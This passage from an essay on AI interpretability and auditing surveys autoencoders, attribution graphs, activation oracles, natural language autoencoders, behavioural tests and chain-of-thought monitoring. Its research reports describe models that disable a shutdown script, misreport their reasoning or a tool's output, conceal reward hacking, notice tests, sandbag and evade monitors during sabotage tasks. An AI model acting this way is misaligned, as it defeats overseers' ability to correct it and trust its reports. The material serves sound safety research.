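The first line turns the activations a into features f, which usually far outnumber the neurons. The second line approximately reconstructs the activations from those features. Training minimises the loss, which combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty on active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually fix the length of the vector that each feature adds to the reconstruction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the features tiny and the vectors long.

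The penalty makes the features easier to read but also causes omissions. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a feature has an activation of 0.5. Switching the feature off lowers the penalty by 0.05, so if the squared error rises by only 0.04, the total loss falls and training favours leaving the feature out. A weak signal can disappear this way even if it affects the decision the auditor is investigating.

After training the autoencoder, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One early autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

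The reconstructions lost a lot of information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but replied that such losses are difficult to convert into computing power. The estimate concerns the autoencoders of 2024, but an auditor who uses any autoencoder has to ask whether the fault lies in what it fails to reconstruct.

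### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how one led to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time. They drew attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. The procedure has six steps:

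1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP neurons. The team used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the outputs of the MLPs instead of rebuilding the activations it receives.
2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers copy the attention patterns (how much information each token takes from the others) from the original model. They also add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the replacement's activations and the real ones.
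3. Calculate the connections. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is roughly its activation multiplied by a constant weight.
4. Prune the graph by removing nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
6. Intervene on those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

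The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, and the original model may compute the answer differently.

One of the team's prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or relied on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The second went directly from Dallas to Austin.

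The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This swap is an interchange intervention of the kind Geiger proposed, and it is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state.

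However, some agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic. The team's technique fixes the altered activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's final output.

The researchers found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model computed. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the hand-labelled diagrams simplify the graphs further. An auditor who finds a biased route in a graph and confirms it by intervention has strong evidence of a fault. An auditor who finds no such route has learned much less, because the route may run through an error node or a part of the graph that was pruned.

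### Wrong answers and misreported reasoning

Attribution graphs can show that a model reached an answer by a different route from the one in its written reasoning. In one case Lindsey and colleagues describe, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model, which had no calculator, gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

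According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer of 4. The next step would multiply the cosine by 5, so the model picked a value that would give 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3. Someone reading only the written reasoning would have seen a calculation that appeared to confirm the user's answer.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in rhyming poems, though in only about half of those they examined. Features for possible rhyme words were active before the model began the line, and changing them changed how the line ended. A reader commenting on Anthropic's summary post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), suggested that the false calculation was a special case of this planning, because in both the model fixed the ending first and then generated steps that led to it.

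An auditor could have found strong evidence without a graph that the user's answer was influencing the calculation, if changing that answer from 4 to 3 had made the supposed cosine drop to 0.6. In a behavioural experiment described in *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models frequently didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In the cosine case, the graph added to this kind of behavioural evidence by showing the steps by which the hint entered the calculation.

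Some faults lie in the part of the computation that attribution graphs take as given. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (November 2025), in an earlier issue of *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two answer options each. The model answered all correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

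They traced the drop to attention. A transformer computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier one, and how well the two match determines how much information passes between the tokens. Harm-detection features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side and reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. An ordinary attribution graph copies the attention patterns without explaining them, so it could not have accounted for the reduced attention. The researchers presented the result as preliminary, but the recovery in accuracy is direct evidence that the refusal feature contributed to the drop.

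### Whether neurons need untangling

Autoencoders and transcoders would be unnecessary if people could read the neurons directly. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that people mostly can. Cammarata worked with Olah on the InceptionV1 research that helped persuade the field of superposition, but now thinks they misread the evidence. Their example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. According to Cammarata, no later part of the network uses that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second example.

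His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated. Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's design for its unreadable final layer. After he retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

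Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" (each the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

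The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those units' activations to zero for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and another model, using only that description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

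inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No auditor could read a trace of that length. A trace of one particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions, though, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

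Work at Anthropic gives Cammarata some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

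Other researchers think Cammarata's essay claims too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes two of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since an auditor might know what most neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

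### From full decomposition to safety work

While Goodfire was arguing for reading whole networks, two of the best-known interpretability teams were giving that goal less priority. Google DeepMind's team was the first, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress.

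Anthropic's team followed a year later, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3. The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This research includes work on misaligned behaviour that is missing from a model's written reasoning, the causes of unwanted behaviour, and how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations.

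Lindsey gives two main practical reasons for tracing decisions through a model's internal parts. First, written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models compute. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led to particular incidents.

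These reasons concern what is useful now and leave open whether full decomposition is possible. An investigator with a known incident can start from one output and follow only the parts of the model that affected it. An auditor looking for unsuspected faults has no such starting point, so a readable account of the whole model would still be valuable for that work. Cammarata's hypothesis would therefore matter a great deal if it holds for the largest models.

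## The case for translating internal states into words

Attribution graphs and autoencoder features need an expert to label them. Some researchers want tools that translate activations into ordinary language, so that an auditor can read what a model represents at a given point without interpreting any features. They include Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Wes Gurnee at Anthropic, and Adam Karvonen and Owain Evans at the research group Truthful AI.

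Proponents of translating internal states into words mainly argue that auditors will need another way to read what a model represents if its written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide. In a simple example from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers without writing any reasoning, so the word "spider" never appears in the transcript.

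The gap is most troublesome in safety tests. Before releasing a model, Anthropic places it in simulated situations where it could do harm, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. If the model represents the situation as a test, its good behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to doubt the model's answer if an auditor asks afterwards whether it had noticed the test: the model might work out the answer only when asked, from clues it had not put together before, and a deceptive model might lie.

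### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

At the end of a forward pass, a language model multiplies its final running vector by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so an analyst can apply this last step early, to the vector from a middle layer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020 as the logit lens, after the usual name for the scores:

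logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the middle-layer vector, norm rescales it, W is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that a middle layer encodes a concept in the same way as the last layer. Early layers often use a different encoding, and the lens then produces unreadable lists. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by first carrying the vector to the final layer. They use the Jacobian, a table of gradients that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the middle vector on each number of the final one:

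J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_middle,t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here t is the position of the token under examination, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average is taken over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. Because it includes later positions, a word can rank highly even when the model is not about to produce it. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

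Averaging separates a model's general tendency to express a concept from how it uses that concept in one prompt, but the average can be wrong for individual cases. In the loan network, the gradient of the score with respect to the district code is −9 for the refused applicant. For the same applicant in district 0, h2 is inactive and the gradient is 0. The average, −4.5, is wrong in both cases.

In safety tests, the lens listed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that were not explicit in the models' outputs. It also listed "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the activations, the models sometimes showed malicious tendencies that had been hidden. This is evidence that the representations affected behaviour. But the lens finds directions that make a model more likely to produce certain words, so removing them may also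 have changed what the model wrote, which in turn may have changed what it did next.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Leverage" could refer to the model's own plan or to something it had detected in the scenario. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. The R-lens reduces noise that affects about the first third of the layers.

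Ayonrinde and Lindsey reduced the noise further with their J++ lens. It uses the R-lens's rules and also sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. A final filter removes spurious words. The J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than both earlier versions. It is still a single map for each layer, so it does not adapt to the prompt.

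### Activation oracles

An auditor who already has a suspicion may prefer to ask about it directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The auditor writes a prompt containing some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive in tone. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activations under investigation at the placeholders:

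h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

In this formula, h is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder, and v is the activation from the other model. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives every activation a suitable size, whichever layer it came from.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the hidden instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the correct answer in each case because they had the original text.

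They then tested whether oracles could find things that were not in the text. One set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle that had never seen activations from these models named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. When a model was following hidden instructions in coded text, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. (On one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.)

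A score of 21% also means that the oracle was wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles frequently guess, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses another difficulty, that an oracle may recover the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Karvonen and colleagues partly ruled this out with models that had learned facts about fictional people. They gave the oracles activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked about, for example, the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training, so they recovered at least some information that was not in the prompt.

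The question can also influence the oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10%. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under audit:

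1. The describer, or "activation verbalizer", receives a single activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both to reduce the same error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

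Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. A fraction of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, so it doesn't need correct descriptions to learn from, which nobody has.

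The loss does not require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions kept improving. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During later training, a penalty kept the describer from drifting too far from this starting point. The fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

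The reconstructor also lets auditors intervene by editing text. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

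### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders in early 2026 to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would eventually use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

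The model seemed to consistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anyone with access to the data could check this finding, so it does not depend on the descriptions of the model's internal states being accurate in every detail.

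Unspoken awareness of being tested was harder to confirm, since nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but one description of its internal state read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, the team took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and had another model grade them for awareness of being tested. A response counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

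Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of a model's internal states indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations. The grader counted recognition of the SWE-bench format as awareness, so part of the 26% may reflect familiarity with a well-known benchmark more than suspicion of a trap.

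Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure in three ways:

- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those the model had written nothing about being tested. Only 2 of 50 internal coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from representing a test. Measured awareness rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
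- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is the weakest support, because a describer given activations with an added "test" vector should mention tests. The other two results are consistent with the model recognising the evaluations, but also with the describer recovering the text from the activation and inferring that it looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a describer could in principle make its own inferences.

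The percentages can be used to compare evaluations but not to estimate how often the model was aware of being tested. In the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the rate at which the model wrote about being tested, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. Describing every token would avoid this, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which the team found impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried describing the average of several neighbouring activations instead. Averaging more activations made it easier to detect fabrication across a long passage, but harder to find a secret word that was prominent at only one point.

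The team also tested the method in an auditing game, where auditors try to find a planted fault. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases in the reward models used to train AI systems, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

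Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. It did not help when agents could search only the training documents used to plant the fault.

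The describer started as a copy of the test model, so its own weights may have contained information about the invented documents. The setup is fair because an auditor of a real model would train the describer in the same way. But a correct description could come partly from the describer's weights instead of the activation.

### Invented detail

Descriptions often contain false statements. For a short rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, the describer quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, and this rate stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved.

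Claims about the general theme of a text were correct more often than claims about names, quotations or other details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. All these measurements concern claims about the input text, which an auditor can read anyway. Nobody has a similar set of known answers for checking claims about a model's unspoken reasoning.

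The loan network shows why good reconstruction does not rule out false claims. The refused applicant's hidden units are (2, 1). Suppose a describer wrote "income 3, debt 1, district 1, two children". A reconstructor could calculate both hidden units from the first three facts and ignore the children. The error would be 0, although the network has no information about children. Alternatively, the describer and reconstructor might use "two children" as a code for h2 = 1. The reconstruction would then depend on the phrase even though it is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

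Both failures occur in practice. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a publicly released autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with false ones, one at a time, only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the method also missed most instances of a topic that the activations were known to contain. Even so, the score came mainly from the gist of the descriptions.

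Dingeto found private codes in small artificial models where the correct description was known exactly. The codes developed in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the codes, depended far less on the coded phrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing Claude's descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. That is evidence against codes based on unusual wording or order, but a code like "two children" would survive translation because the French sentence makes the same false claim.

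Later work has reduced false claims but not eliminated them. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) recover a version of the source text from the activation and then have a separate model answer questions about it, so the auditor can inspect the intermediate text. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final phase of training. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

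Bazzani and Mossing also provide some of the best evidence that descriptions contain useful information. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not readily report. After the first 100 rounds of training, however, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model had solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

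They were less successful at identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and longer training did not help. Activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Anthropic similarly tested whether tools that read activations could help predict the effect of editing a prompt, and found that none of them improved on reading the transcript alone.

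Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to read descriptions for recurring themes, check factual claims against the input, and confirm any conclusion by other means. They followed this advice in another case from the Opus 4.6 audit. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, as if the tool had produced it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the suggestion that the model had worked out the answer early. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the tool's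 result when it answered.

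## The case for testing behaviour before looking inside

Researchers who read a model's internal states usually check their findings by changing something and watching how the model behaves. Some auditors would start with the behaviour. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, describes an audit as probing a system systematically and measuring its outputs, "without direct access to the internals of that system". According to *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), the book grew out of a call from a human rights lawyer whose firm was negotiating a settlement with a large social media platform. Outsiders like that firm rarely get to see a company's model weights.

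Supporters of testing behaviour first argue that auditors can do a great deal without looking inside a model. A refused loan harms the applicant whatever happened in the hidden layers, and auditors can measure harm from outputs, as researchers did when they compared a health-cost algorithm's scores with patients' actual illnesses. Auditors can also use outputs to identify causes, because changing an input is an intervention, just as patching an activation is.

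Nanda and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, have full access to their company's models but still recommend trying the easiest methods first and building complicated ones only after those fail. They rank methods by effort rather than access, so their list of simple methods includes rewriting prompts and reading a model's written reasoning, but also probes and steering, which require white-box access. Attribution graphs qualify too if a team already has the tools to draw them easily. The team used to think that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous. It now thinks that both white-box and black-box methods can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis with evidence from several sources.

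The team's experience with sparse autoencoders influenced this advice. They spent much of 2024 on the method and expected classifiers built on its features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers simpler methods for answering a definite question.

### Paired tests

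The basic behavioural experiment changes one attribute of a case, holds everything else fixed, and compares the two outputs. Averaging over many cases gives the attribute's mean effect:

dᵢ = f(xᵢ, A = 1) − f(xᵢ, A = 0)

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error of D = s / √n

Here A is the attribute, xᵢ is everything else about case i, f is the model's output, n is the number of cases, and s is the standard deviation of the differences across cases. For a reasonably large random sample, D ± 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

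For the refused loan applicant, changing only the district from 1 to 0 moves the score from 1 to 4, so d = 1 − 4 = −3. Other applicants with a debt of 1 get different results:

| Income | Score in district 0 | Score in district 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose an auditor draws 100 applicants at random and gets 25 at each income. The mean effect is −2.25 points, s is 2.5, and the standard error is 2.5/√100 = 0.25. The confidence interval runs from about −2.74 to −1.76, so chance is a poor explanation for the effect. Comparing 100 applicants from one district with 100 different people from the other, with the same mix of incomes, would give a standard error of about 0.52, because differences between the applicants would add noise that pairing removes.

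The mean loss is 2.25 points, but no applicant loses that amount. Half lose nothing, and the other half would get the loan in district 0 but not in district 1. An auditor should therefore look at how the differences vary with income, and count how many decisions change as well as measuring the change in points.

The standard error measures only random variation from sampling. It does not show whether the sample resembles the bank's real applicants, or whether the edit changed only one thing. A district code is easy to change on its own, but in hiring tests a different name on a CV may suggest a different age or social class as well as a different ethnicity. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating each prompt averages out some of this variation, but n is still the number of distinct cases, so a CV run a thousand times counts once.

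### Automated search

A paired test requires someone to choose the attribute. Automated search needs less guidance, because another language model writes the test prompts. It typically works as follows:

1. A person gives the auditing model a short instruction, such as to find out whether the target hides its mistakes from users.
2. The auditing model invents a scenario and plays the user. If the target tries to use a tool, such as a file search, the auditing model makes up the result.
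3. A judge, usually a third model, scores the transcript for the behaviours of interest.
4. The auditing model writes variations on the prompts that scored highest, and people read the worst transcripts.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, follows roughly this pattern. Prompt-writing tools of this kind were among the most useful to auditors in AuditBench, a collection of models with planted faults. Once a search has found a bad response, the auditor can run paired tests, removing or changing one part of the prompt at a time to learn which parts triggered it.

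Automation also makes very large tests practical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour (conduct the developers did not intend) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags depends on what the graders look for, so the comparison is more informative than either count alone.

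### Written reasoning as a trace

The text a language model writes before its answer is a ready-made trace that auditors can read without access to weights or activations. Companies often show outsiders only a summary, however, so an external auditor may still need their cooperation. The text can also be part of the computation. A forward pass can do only a limited amount of work, so on a hard problem a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several organisations, recommends investing in monitoring this text alongside other safety methods, but warns that such monitoring may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

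Nanda's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to investigate why it sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems when it received a message saying that it would shut down when it requested the next one. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The written reasoning suggested that this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, came from confusion. The model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

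The researchers took their hypothesis from the model's reasoning and tested it by editing the prompt, so their conclusion does not depend on the reasoning being faithful. The edit shows that the conflicting instructions mattered. It is weaker evidence that nothing else did, since a model with some tendency to keep running might also obey a clear order. The researchers stopped there because they wanted to know whether the behaviour had a benign explanation, and they had found one that made a correct prediction.

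A model's written reasoning can leave out much of what influenced its answer. In the 2025 hint experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are only a baseline. Comparing the answers with and without the hint revealed an influence that the written reasoning usually omitted, which is a reason to prefer paired tests to reading the reasoning.

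*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which written reasoning can fail as evidence, and proposes a measure suited to each:

- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model settles on an answer first and then writes an argument for it. The "necessity" measure concerns whether the model needs the text to reach its answer.
- In encoded reasoning, the text carries information that a reader would not see in it. "Paraphrasability" concerns whether the reasoning still works after someone rewords it.
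- In internalised reasoning, the model computes the answer internally and the text is little more than filler. "Substantivity" concerns whether the content of the text matters.

The researchers trained test models to show each fault and found that the warning signs appeared at different stages of training for different faults. They therefore recommend checking repeatedly during training instead of once at the end. All three measures compare outputs, so auditors can use them without interpreting any activations.

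### Models that need to write less

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. In September, its model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misconduct from the reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is also better at shaping its reasoning on request. The news site Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on this kind of control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

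In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and OpenAI found no sign that it conceals messages in innocent-looking text.

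In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured how much models can do when prevented from reasoning in text. They tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks and fitted a curve for each model relating its success rate to the time a person needs for a question. GPT-5.5's success rate fell to 50% on questions that take a person about three minutes. The 50% point had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and they projected that it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

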